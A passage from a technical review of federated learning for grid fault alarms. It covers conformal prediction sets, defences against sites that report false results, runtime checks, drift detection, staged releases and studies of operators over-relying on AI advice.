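The federation needs at least $2K/c$ calibration cases for each combination of group and label. With fewer, the bounds will be too wide for any sets except those that always include the label. For five utilities and a limit of 10 percentage points, that means 100 salt faults with old sensors and 100 with new ones. Coast could supply nearly all of them, because the requirement applies to the federation as a whole.

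Reducing the gap in coverage between groups makes the prediction sets larger. In a test on American census data about education, with four clients, lowering the limit on the gap from 20 to 10 percentage points raised the average set size from 4.0 labels to 5.0. An operator with seconds to act could do little with five labels. FedCF also limits only the difference between groups, so 70% coverage of salt faults for both types of sensor would satisfy it.

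Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026), in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, aim for the full target rate in every group, including groups that overlap. Their method sorts cases by the exact combination of groups they belong to, so that no case counts twice, and each client sends a summary of its scores for each combination. Here too, summarising the scores loosens the guarantee slightly. The groups must be defined in advance and recognisable from the measurements. "Alarms in humid weather" would qualify, but "salt faults" would not, because the operator does not yet know the cause.

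### Sites that report false results

All these methods rely on what the sites report. In conformal prediction, a site with a tenth of the calibration events could ruin a 90% threshold by reporting the worst possible score for every event. The threshold would rise so far that every prediction set contained every label, which would make coverage 100% but the sets useless.

In Rob-FCP, a defence by Kang and colleagues, each client sends the server a histogram of its scores. The server measures how far each histogram is from its nearest neighbours, excludes the clients with the largest distances, and calculates the threshold from the rest. Honest clients must outnumber dishonest ones, and the server must know how many events each client really has. A dishonest client can still submit a histogram close to the honest ones, but this limits the damage it can do.

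Like the filters for training updates, this defence could exclude Coast for being different, because the model's predictions are less confident for salt faults. The threshold would then be too low for Coast's own alarms. Kang and colleagues argue that score histograms differ less between honest clients than training updates do, which makes this mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to check reported test results. The server publishes the model, a maximum acceptable loss and a number that changes each round to stop clients from reusing old proofs. Each client tests the model on its own data. If the loss is below the maximum, the client sends a proof of this without revealing the loss itself. The server then counts the valid proofs.

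The method is fast. For a model that reads handwritten digits, a client took 0.41 to 0.49 seconds to test the model and make the proof, and the server took about 0.32 seconds to check it. Each proof was 0.79 kilobytes. For a model that recognises physical activities from phone sensors, the reported figures were 0.12 to 0.13 seconds, 0.10 seconds and 0.26 kilobytes. These are all roughly a third of the figures for digits, and only a third of the clients in the activity test produced a valid proof, so the averages probably include clients that sent nothing.

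The proofs are quick because they establish little. Commey and colleagues acknowledge that the current version checks only whether a number is below the maximum. It does not check that the number came from running the model on any data. If the maximum is 0.5, Coast could enter 0.3 without testing anything and obtain a valid proof. Commey and colleagues nevertheless write in their security analysis that a malicious client cannot falsely claim a low loss. That would be true only of a version that proved the whole calculation, which would take much longer for a large network. The system also relies on a trusted initial setup, and the utilities would learn only whether the model passed or failed at each site, not how badly it failed.

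Signed hardware records like those in VerifiableFL could show that the agreed test program ran on a particular model and dataset, but Coast could still choose its easiest events for the test. To prevent this, each utility could publish a hash of its test events before the model arrives and let an engineer from another utility check a random sample of the labels against the repair records on site.

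## Checking a federated model while it is in use

No matter how well the five utilities test a model on past events, the operator at Coast cannot tell from the results whether the label now on the screen is right. The operator needs a check of that label that finishes before they act on it. Slower checks still matter because they determine which model runs in the control room and how soon somebody notices that it is out of date.

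### Time budgets for a control room

Suppose the operator has ten seconds between an alarm and the decision to cut off a line, and needs nine of them to read the display and think. That leaves one second for the automatic checks. The utilities allow a week to approve a new version of the model, and their engineers review the current version every month.

| Check | Time or work | When it can help |
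|---|---|---|
| Small detector on grid measurements | About 50 microseconds | Before the operator acts |
| Conformal prediction set with a stored threshold | One comparison per label | Before the operator acts |
| Simulation of 15 possible failures on a small grid | About 250 milliseconds | Before the operator acts |
| Exact SHAP values for 16 measurements | 65,536 combinations | Usually afterwards |
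| TraceFL | 3.7 seconds per output | Afterwards |
| Action plan from a language model | About 17 seconds | Afterwards |
| Audit of VerifiableFL's signed records | 19 seconds | Before release |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for 1,000 rounds | About 30 hours | Before release |
| Acceptance test at each site | Hours to days | Before release |
| Retraining without one client | One full training | After an incident |

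The times for the detector, the simulation and the action plan come from tests that Kekatos and colleagues ran on a laptop for RESILAGENT, their grid design. If one run of the alarm model also took 50 microseconds, computing exact SHAP values would take about 3.3 seconds with a single reference event and 105 seconds with 32. An estimate from a few thousand runs would fit within one second but would be less accurate.

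### Checks on a single alarm

The simplest check is whether the measurements lie within the range of the training data. Nobody in the federation has all the training data, so each utility has to set the limits from its own records. This is probably better anyway, because limits wide enough for all five grids would let through a humidity that is normal at Coast but that Inland has never recorded. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, lists several kinds of input that fall outside a model's training data, including new kinds of event, corrupted readings and deliberate manipulation. An unusual input is a reason for caution, but the model may still label it correctly.

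The model's uncertainty is another warning sign. A fixed threshold on its output probability is risky because averaging can distort a network's confidence. A conformal prediction set calibrated at Coast is safer, and a simple rule would be to warn the operator whenever the set contains more than one label.

Measuring the current at both ends of a line provides a check that doesn't depend on the model. On a healthy line, the current entering at one end nearly equals the current leaving at the other. If the model reports a line fault while the two currents agree, the label is doubtful. The 2026 paper *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* describes a stricter check, which blocks any action by a learned grid controller that violates fixed safety constraints. It also treats frequent blocking as a sign that the controller is poorly suited to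 its task. The utilities could similarly count the fault labels that fail the comparison of currents at each site. A rising count at Coast would be a reason to examine the model before anyone had confirmed a mistake.

Kekatos and colleagues tested a physical check on a simulated grid with 14 connection points. They falsified the voltage readings at two of them by about twice the normal measurement noise. A simple detector that used the gaps between the readings and a physical model of the grid ranked a falsified sample above a clean one 82% of the time. A neural network that received only the raw readings did so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the falsification was at least three times the noise, the simple detector reached 95%. The detector would do worse in a real control room if the physical model had to estimate the state of the grid from the same sensors it was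 checking.

When a check fails, the control room can fall back on a simpler method, such as the fixed rules it used before it adopted the model. This helps only if the simpler method is more accurate than the model on the alarms that fail the check. Suppose a tenth of alarms fail, and the model labels 60% of those correctly and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. Switching to fixed rules for the failing alarms would raise this to 93% if the rules got 75% of them right, but lower it to 90.5% if they got only 50% right. The utilities should therefore test the fallback on unusual events, because its average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it handles them.

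RESILAGENT combines several of these checks. In the proposed design, software agents merge grid data with camera images, weather warnings and signs of hacking. A simulation of the grid tests possible responses, and a language model then drafts a plan. Low-risk steps may run automatically, but any high-impact action must pass the simulation and get the operator's approval.

Kekatos and colleagues tested much less than they designed. They ran the whole chain on one incident, with stand-ins for the cameras and the shared ledger. The run took 255 seconds, including 237 to retrain the detector, a step that a live system would skip. They estimate that a live decision would take 17 seconds, which is fast enough for an operator planning the next half hour but exceeds the ten-second limit. They have not yet tested the federated training, in which they plan to combine updates through secure aggregation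 and sign each one so that they can trace harmful contributions. A signature identifies who sent an update, but if masks hide the updates, nobody can tell which one was harmful.

### Random checks on live outputs

A vertical federation is harder to check in live use because another company computes part of every output. Suppose Coast runs a model with a weather service that supplies data on salt in the air. For each alarm, the service runs its part of the model and sends Coast a list of numbers, but Coast can't see whether the service used the right data, or even the right model.

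*On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a dishonest partner behaves honestly during training, then alters its model and adds a fixed pattern of noise to its data. When the partner attacked every output, accuracy fell by an average of 34.49 percentage points across four datasets. Three existing defences, which look for unusual numbers, caught only 29% of the altered outputs.

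Their remedy, VeFIA, recomputes a secret random sample of the outputs.

1. Before training, trusted hardware at the weather service stores a hash of the service's data. After training, once the model has passed an accuracy test, it stores a hash of the model too.
2. In live use, the service computes all its results in the ordinary way on a fast processor.
3. Coast secretly tells the trusted hardware which cases to check. The hardware confirms the hashes and runs the first layers of the service's model on those cases. An independent coordinator runs the remaining layers.
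4. Coast compares the two sets of results. A mismatch means that the service has changed something.

The service can't behave well only when someone is looking, because it doesn't know which cases Coast has chosen. If it alters a fraction $K$ of $N$ outputs and Coast checks $m$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - \binom{N-KN}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m} \approx 1-(1-K)^m.$$

If the service alters 5% of the outputs, 100 random checks catch at least one altered output with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. If it alters only one output in a thousand, the same 100 checks catch it 9.5% of the time. Random checks therefore work against a partner who cheats often, but they will probably miss one who falsifies a single important alarm.

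VeFIA adds almost no delay. Its checks run in parallel with the ordinary computation, and the two finished within 0.56% of each other on average. Huang and colleagues chose the sample size to make the two times match, so this figure is little evidence of how fast the checks are. On two tabular datasets, the hardware could check more than a third of the cases in the time available. On two image datasets, which need larger networks, it could check fewer than 80 cases out of 15,000 or more.

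The sample size also affects the main claim, that VeFIA has a 99.99% chance of detecting tampering that affects more than 5.4% of outputs. That threshold is an average over all four datasets. By the formula above, it is about 0.1% or less for the tabular data, but 11.7% and 16.2% for the images. The experiments put the image thresholds slightly lower, probably because it takes very many trials to distinguish a 99.8% chance of detection from a 99.99% chance.

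The design suits a bank that scores thousands of card payments at a time. A control room with 20 alarms a day would take five days to collect 100 checks, so it might as well check every alarm. Even then, the result would arrive too late to act on, because the experiments assumed that communication between the partner and the coordinator takes one second.

Live measurements are a more serious problem because the hardware checks data against a hash stored before training, and this morning's salt reading did not exist then. The weather service could feed a false reading to both computations, and their results would still match. To prevent this, Coast would need sensors that sign their own readings. Huang and colleagues also assume that the coordinator never colludes with the partner and that nobody attacks the hardware through side channels. They rejected zero-knowledge proofs, which would avoid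 the reliance on hardware, because larger models require more computation to generate them.

### Releasing a new version and taking it back

A new version should first pass a test at each site. One such test is the audit in *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?*, which keeps a site on its local model unless the federated one is demonstrably better. A model that passes can still fail on live data, so engineers usually introduce it in stages.

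A shadow deployment runs the new version on live alarms without using its output, and a canary release gives it a small share of the live work. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes both methods and warns that engineers who roll back to an earlier model have to restore its data processing too, because the model may depend on old definitions of its inputs. In a federation, each utility controls its own processing. If Coast has changed the units of a voltage reading since the last release, restoring last month's model would work at the other four utilities but fail at Coast.

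Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026), in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, recommend releasing a federated model to a few pilot sites before the rest. They base this advice on a literature review and did not test it themselves. The choice of pilot sites matters a good deal when sites differ. A successful week at Inland would provide very little evidence about how the model handles salt faults, so Coast should be among the first sites to run the new version in shadow.

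A week is also too short to measure accuracy precisely. If Coast has three alarms a day, it collects only 21. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin on an accuracy figure from 21 cases is about 30 percentage points, so the figure can reveal only a gross failure. Engineers can learn more in that week by concentrating on the alarms that the old and new versions label differently. Only those alarms can make one version more accurate than the other, and there may be few enough for a crew to inspect them all.

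The evidence that staged release pays off is weaker than its popularity suggests. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a policy called RAR that can retrain a model, alert a person or roll back. It retrains only if a detector reports a change, enough labels are available and accuracy has measurably fallen. Every retrained model then goes through a two-stage canary release. They scored each policy on a stream of cases by

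$$U = \text{correct predictions} - C_r N_r - C_a N_a - C_b N_b,$$

where $N_r$, $N_a$ and $N_b$ count the retrainings, alerts and rollbacks, and each $C$ is the cost of one. An alert cost 5% as much as retraining and a rollback 20%.

RAR's designers predicted that it would never do meaningfully worse than simpler policies, but it did. When retraining was penalized no more than a single wrong prediction, removing the canary stage improved the score on 11 of 13 streams. On a stream with deliberately corrupted data, which rollback was designed to handle, RAR did roll back, but policies that simply retrained still scored higher. RAR did better when retraining was heavily penalized. On four streams, over a limited range of penalties, it beat retraining at every detected change, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing.

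These streams were not federated, and retraining and mistakes have different consequences for the utilities. Retraining takes the cooperation of five companies, so it will usually be a greater burden than one mislabelled alarm. The score also weights every mistake equally, although cutting off a town is far worse than making a needless inspection. A canary stage that slightly lowers the average score could still be worthwhile if it prevents one such cutoff.

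### Detecting change when labels come late

Between releases, the model stays the same while the grid changes. Engineers call this drift, and its three forms depend on the measurements $x$ and the true cause $y$ of an alarm.

- Data drift changes $P(x)$, the pattern of the measurements. Coast's new solar farm shifts the usual voltages.
- Label drift changes $P(y)$, how common each cause is. A wet winter washes the insulators, and salt faults become rare.
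- Concept drift changes $P(y \mid x)$, what the measurements mean. Coast replaces its sensors, and a flicker that used to indicate a salt fault now indicates a loose connection.

A monitor can detect data drift by comparing this week's measurements with last year's. Concept drift is harder to detect. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that no method can detect it without labels if the meaning of the measurements changes while the measurements themselves look the same. Naveed and colleagues found that true labels are often unavailable in live systems, so engineers use changes in the inputs and outputs as a substitute.

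Monitors that work without labels can fail completely. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated classifier for mental-health outcomes whose precision, the share of its positive results that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. A monitor with immediate access to labels raised the alarm soon after the decline began. When labels were a week late, the alarm came several simulation steps later, with each step representing about 1.7 days. With the delays of months or years that are realistic in mental health, the alarm never came. Payment fraud has a similar problem because the true label arrives 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

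Coast gets its labels from repair crews. If a crew takes two weeks to report, there will be 42 alarms before the first label arrives. Measuring accuracy to within ten percentage points requires about 185 labelled alarms, which would take roughly another two months to collect. Coast could shorten the wait by sending crews quickly to a small random sample of alarms, including some that nobody doubts.

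Sadeghian and colleagues handle the delay by calculating accuracy and other measures that depend on labels as of the date of the latest labels, while checking the measurements themselves in the present. A frozen sensor at Coast would therefore trigger a warning at once, although the accuracy figures would still describe the grid of two weeks ago.

The aggregator in a federation can't see the utilities' measurements. *Shift Happens* (2025) notes that the aggregator has to infer drift from updates or limited statistics, and that updates from a client whose data have changed can make the model worse for clients whose data have not. Each utility therefore has to run its own monitor.

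The right response depends on the type of drift. *FedDAA* (2025) criticises earlier federated methods for treating every change as concept drift and discarding old data that is still useful. The solar farm changes the voltages at Coast, but Coast's old records of salt faults may still be valid. After the sensor replacement, however, the model would learn the wrong meaning from the old records.

A monitor that tests every day will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) offers a single limit on false alarms that still holds when engineers change the model or its thresholds, but it leaves use in a live federation for later work.

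### Signed reports from each site

FAIR-O, the system of signed reports that Ge and Koshizuka propose, would give the other utilities some view of conditions at Coast. Each site monitors itself at three levels:

- The infrastructure level covers computers, networks and storage.
- The data level covers freshness, completeness, origin and changes of format.
- The trust level covers compliance with the agreed rules on data use.

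Fixed rules turn these observations into a short summary. A small language model can explain the summary to local staff, but the evidence does not depend on the model.

The prototype's two participants ran on one computer. In one experiment, each participant could inspect signed trust scores for the other's synthetic datasets. One air-quality dataset had complete documentation but scored badly because it supplied no live operating data. In another experiment, the two participants trained a model on factory records after the experimenters had damaged one side's data by raising its share of missing values to 14.1%, flipping 16 labels and adding noise. The two experiments are not connected, and the trust scores do not yet affect aggregation, so it is unknown whether the scores would have protected the model.

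With the prototype's signatures, an outside auditor also could not be sure who wrote a report. The prototype uses a method called HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and verifies a signature, so anyone able to check Coast's report could also forge one. Ordinary digital signatures would solve this problem, but they would not stop Coast from reporting that its data are fresh when they are not.

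GUARDIAN-FC, a design described in *Can One Safety Loop Guard Them All?* (Veeraragavan and Nygård, 2025), would act on such reports automatically. It would repeat a four-step cycle, for example once a second.

1. Every site and the aggregator send signed measurements of their current state.
2. A monitor compares these, and a forecast for the next cycle, with a list of rules.
3. If a site breaks a rule or is about to, the controller sends a signed command.
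4. A tamper-evident log records the command and the replies.

One rule stops the job if a site has used up its differential privacy budget. Another isolates a participant after two failed checks on its encrypted data. These rules protect the computation and its privacy, so a model that mislabels every salt fault would not trigger any of them. The utilities could add a rule on, say, the share of alarms outside Coast's normal range. Veeraragavan and Nygård describe three scenarios but have not built the system or measured how fast it responds. They leave to future research the danger that operators will ignore alerts if there are too many.

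### When a real change looks like a fault

An automatic gate is especially likely to shut out an honest client for being unusual just after a real change. When the solar farm opens, Coast's updates will differ from the other four clients' updates and from its own past ones. They are also the updates most needed to keep the model working at Coast.

Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, propose a gate that measures the distance between the weights of each pair of clients:

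$$d_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert w_i\rVert + \lVert w_j\rVert\big)}$$

If Inland's weights are (3, 4) and Coast's are (3, 0), their lengths are 5 and 3, which average 4, and the distance between them is also 4, so $d$ is 4/4 = 1. Identical models would score 0. The server can remove a client that is too far from the others, whether the cause is an attack, a labelling error or a real change in its data. In the paper's only test, ten simulated clients held similar amounts of synthetic medical data and none stood out, so the test doesn't show whether the gate catches bad clients or how often it removes good ones. The server also has to see each client's weights, which secure aggregation would prevent.

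Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, used real hospital data from three medical federations of four to six sites to test aggregation rules that resist bad clients. Rules that ignored the size of each hospital's dataset consistently reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, even if it was honest. In a heart-disease federation, this was the smallest hospital, with 6% of the training data. In the other two, the rules tended to penalise larger hospitals. Weighting by size caused a different problem. If one client holds more than half the data, a weighted median returns that client's values, so Inland could end up determining the model.

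Malkani also measured the damage from an attack separately from the effect of losing the attacker's honest data. In a federation for classifying skin images, leaving out the largest hospital's data reduced accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points. Under rules that counted hospitals equally, sabotage by that hospital reduced it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. Wrongly excluding a large honest client can therefore do more harm than the attack the gate is meant to stop. Under rules that depended on size, sabotage did more harm than losing the data, reducing accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points.

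Loosening the gate is also risky. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns that when honest clients vary widely, a malicious update can pass as an unusual but honest one.

Giving borderline updates less weight, instead of only accepting or rejecting them, reduces the problem. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) simulates 240 add-on vehicle devices from 12 vendors. The server scores each training update from 0 to 1, based on its size and direction, its effect on a test set, the state of the device and the client's history. It accepts updates above 0.62, rejects those below 0.45 and gives less weight to those in between. When all clients were honest, the server accepted 91.4% of updates, reduced the weight of 6.1% and rejected 2.5%. When a fifth of the clients were malicious, it still accepted 18.7% of the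 harmful updates.

A related gate decides whether a device may install new software. It can allow the request, quarantine the device or issue a "challenge", a request for fresh evidence or a human review. Decisions took 44 milliseconds on average, against a limit of 100, and the gate wrongly quarantined 2.6% of normal requests. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because all the data were synthetic and the paper gives two different figures, 0.690 and 0.612, for how well plain federated averaging detected intrusions under attack.

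Puppala's simulation also included a heatwave that changed temperatures and voltages at one vendor. The change was real, but the gate could still delay that vendor's updates and require more evidence. Coast would most want to know how long the delay lasted and how much it reduced accuracy, but the paper reports neither.

The utilities can reduce the harm from such delays by deciding in advance what ends them. Sadeghian and colleagues make the conditions for resuming retraining after a rollback depend on its cause. If the cause was corrupted data, retraining stays blocked until the data recover or a time limit expires. If it was poor accuracy, a severe enough decline can lift the block early. In a test added after they had seen their main results, this let the model resume adapting when a single fixed waiting period did not.

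At Coast, a frozen sensor would justify the first kind of hold, which would last until the sensor was repaired. The solar farm calls for the second kind, while a crew checks a sample of recent labels. If the labels are right, the aggregator should admit the update, no matter how unusual it looks, and test the resulting model at the other four sites before they adopt it. Until then, Coast can run a model adapted to its own grid.

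## What is known about operators' trust

Tests and release gates protect the grid only if the operator at Coast responds sensibly to the model's labels. Experiments mostly point to overreliance as the danger. People often follow wrong outputs, and an explanation can make them more likely to do so. Many engineers expect a different problem, also plausible, in which opacity makes operators distrust the model. *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) states that the "black-box" nature of machine-learning detectors reduces operators' trust. By the same reasoning, operators should trust a federated model even less, because it hides its sources as well as its reasons.

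### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the operator's belief that the model performs its task well, whereas reliance is the behaviour of following its output. Reliance is appropriate if the operator follows the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
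| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, points out that clinicians' reliance on AI can change while their stated confidence stays the same, so a questionnaire about trust cannot provide the data for this table.

How often operators agree with the model is not enough to show whether their trust is well placed either. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 alarms correctly, and two operators each reject ten of its labels. One rejects the ten wrong labels and makes 100 correct decisions. The other rejects ten at random, typically nine right labels and one wrong one, and makes 82 correct decisions. Both agree with the model 90% of the time, but the second operator would have made 90 correct decisions by accepting every label.

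### The argument from opacity

The argument that hidden information leads to bad decisions has four steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. The operator cannot see why the model gave an output, whose data shaped it or how well the model works locally. This is true of many federations, and secure aggregation and federation-wide averages make it worse.
2. The operator therefore cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. This is only partly true, because operators also have their own measurements and experience.
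3. Unable to choose, the operator either ignores the alarms or follows them blindly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) makes this argument about security analysts, and the healthcare review found both kinds of behaviour among clinicians. However, opacity is not the only possible cause.
4. Showing the missing information would solve the problem. Researchers have tested this for reasons, with mixed results. They do not appear to have tested it for contributors or local test results.

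Several other causes could produce the same behaviour. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes analysts' fatigue to the volume of alerts, their erratic quality and the lack of context. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people often stop using an aid because of its false alarms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. If Coast's operators ignore the model because half its alarms are false, explaining each alarm will not help much.

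### How often people follow wrong advice

Some of the largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. All of them could see the image, so they had the evidence they needed to reject the wrong suggestions.

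In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Some of that gap may be because the aid made its mistakes on harder cases. The clinicians' confidence did not vary with whether the aid was right, so asking them how sure they felt would not have identified the wrong diagnoses.

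The best evidence on working security analysts is Microsoft's trial of its own product, an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports results for 167 professionals who each classified 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and brief explanations, and a control group worked without the agent. The first group also learned that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. These rates matched the emails they received. Each set of 25 included one false verdict of each kind, with a plausible but false explanation.

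Analysts who saw the agent's false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. For false "malicious" verdicts, the error rates were 54% for analysts who saw the verdict and 48% for the control group, not a significant difference. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's warnings uncritically. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because each analyst saw only one such email and the trial could easily have missed a difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

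The agent's verdicts still helped analysts clear harmless emails. Analysts who saw the verdicts correctly cleared 86% of these emails, compared with 65% for the control group. In a queue with 19 harmless emails, they made about four more correct decisions on those emails but missed 0.29 more attacks. On these figures, the "not malicious" verdicts did more good than harm unless missing an attack was more than about 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless email. At Coast, the equivalent of a missed attack would be labelling a real line fault as a broken sensor, which could well be worse than 14 needless inspections.

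### What explanations change

Bono's trial cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the verdicts. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts with and without explanations, using a system that detects attacks on drones. They divided 57 people with some experience of AI into three equal groups. The first saw only the detector's verdicts. The second also had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals (changes to the input that would change the verdict) and related tools. The third could ask a chatbot about the same material.

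All participants judged the same 20 alerts, and the detector was wrong about six. Its stated confidence was deliberately unreliable, so participants could not just trust its confident verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues recorded each participant's decisions before and after using the interface, which let them measure both kinds of appropriate reliance.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
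|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Corrected their own mistake when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own right answer when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations improved people's accuracy but made them much worse at rejecting the detector's wrong verdicts. Both happened because people agreed with the detector more often, and it was right on 14 of the 20 alerts. Accepting every verdict would have scored 70%. The chatbot group scored about the same, and the dashboard group did only slightly better.

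The two groups with explanations reported almost identical trust, 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, but differed greatly in their ability to resist wrong verdicts, a difference that a survey of trust alone would not have revealed. The reported significance levels for reliance look too strong for 57 people whose scores varied so much, perhaps because the tests treated several decisions by one person as independent. The participants were also not drone operators, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

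Explanations don't always raise trust. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (2026), Roch, Sievers and colleagues studied 139 people with security knowledge who had to decide which internet domains to block. Those who received explanations reported lower trust and performed no better. Roch and colleagues suggest that participants had their own criteria, and that seeing the model's decision boundaries made them doubt it. An engineer at Coast might likewise doubt a model after seeing a humidity threshold that makes sense only at Inland.

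The format of an explanation may matter as much as its presence. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 students who judged alerts. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence display alone, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with counterfactuals, and 82% with a confidence bar that could be expanded to show the reason. Novices tended to accept the written reasons too readily. The study had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show that any of the four was better than nothing. Its "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire, which measures attitude rather than whether people trusted the right outputs.

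Medicine has more studies, though most are small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, with a median of ten clinicians per study. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted the AI's classification in 86% of the cases that were deliberately misclassified.

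Both studies with good safety results used designs meant to counter over-reliance. One added deliberate friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Ordinary heat maps had less effect. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons, accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. In another study, 45 physicians in a working emergency department did not change their diagnoses when given an AI model with heat maps.

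Air traffic control is closer to the utilities' situation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 experienced controllers and 10 students with a tool that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. When the tool displayed the alternative routes it had evaluated, mental workload fell and controllers were more willing to use it. These results do not show whether the controllers would have noticed a bad suggestion.

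### What federation adds

No published experiment appears to have measured how people rely on the outputs of a federated model. Nguyen and colleagues' detector was trained centrally, and Bono does not describe Microsoft's agent as federated. *FedFiTS* (2025), a paper on federated learning in healthcare, leaves clinicians' trust to future research, and Kuo and colleagues call for work on how people interact with federated systems. *New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research* surveyed people's views on using federated learning for research, but approval of the method does not show that people would use its outputs well.

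Control rooms have so far offered few opportunities for such an experiment. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) described AI decision support in grid operators' control rooms as "still in its infancy". One of the first tools in use, GridOptions, gives operators several plans for relieving an overloaded grid and leaves the choice to them.

Federation could affect how much operators rely on the model's labels in ways that none of these experiments covers. The operator at Coast usually doesn't know which utilities shaped a label. An operator who hears that five companies trained the model might think it is better tested than it is, or might think a label is less relevant to Coast. Either reaction could be wrong for a particular alarm. Trust between the companies is a separate matter. Kuo and colleagues argue that a successful pilot can show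 new organisations that a collaboration is trustworthy, but an operator can't learn from the pilot which labels to reject.

The model can also change when nothing has changed at Coast. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* argues that operators need an accurate picture of what an AI system can and cannot do, and have to keep that picture up to date. Suppose Coast's operators learn over several months that the label "broken sensor" is usually wrong in fog, and they start ignoring it. Updates from the other utilities then fix the problem in the next version. Out of habit, the operators keep ignoring the label even though it is now useful, and they have no reason to notice unless someone tells them. This can happen with any model that receives updates, but in a federation the local engineers may not know what changed either.

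Average results may be the most dangerous of these problems. If the model is only 60% accurate at Coast, an operator there who believes a good federation-wide figure and accepts every label will be wrong four times in ten. Operators at Coast therefore need a local figure to rely on the model sensibly, but there is little reason to think it would be enough. Bono's analysts received accuracy figures that were correct for their own queues, and many still missed the planted attack.

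### What engineers offer operators

The usual remedy is to show which measurements mattered most, as the dashboard in the drone study did. *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba, 2026) shortens the list by removing redundant inputs. Its detector, which distinguishes cyberattacks from natural disturbances on a grid, performed slightly better with about 27 measurements than with all 112. The shorter list would help an engineer examine the model, but 27 measurements are still too many to read during an alarm. The paper presents the smaller set as easier to interpret but does not list a test with operators among its contributions. Rankings from a federated model may also be unfaithful to the model when the clients' data differ greatly, as the Grad-CAM tests suggested for explanations.

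ExCYDER, the system that Popoola and colleagues designed for networks of solar panels, batteries and similar equipment, checks each explanation before an analyst sees it. Its detector is an ensemble of decision trees, so every alert has a path of yes-or-no rules behind it. The system compares that path with the alert's SHAP values in three ways:

- Overlap measures how many of the measurements in the rules are also among those with the highest SHAP values.
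- Direction measures whether each measurement pushed the result the way the rule implies.
- Coverage measures how much of the total SHAP importance belongs to the measurements that appear in both.

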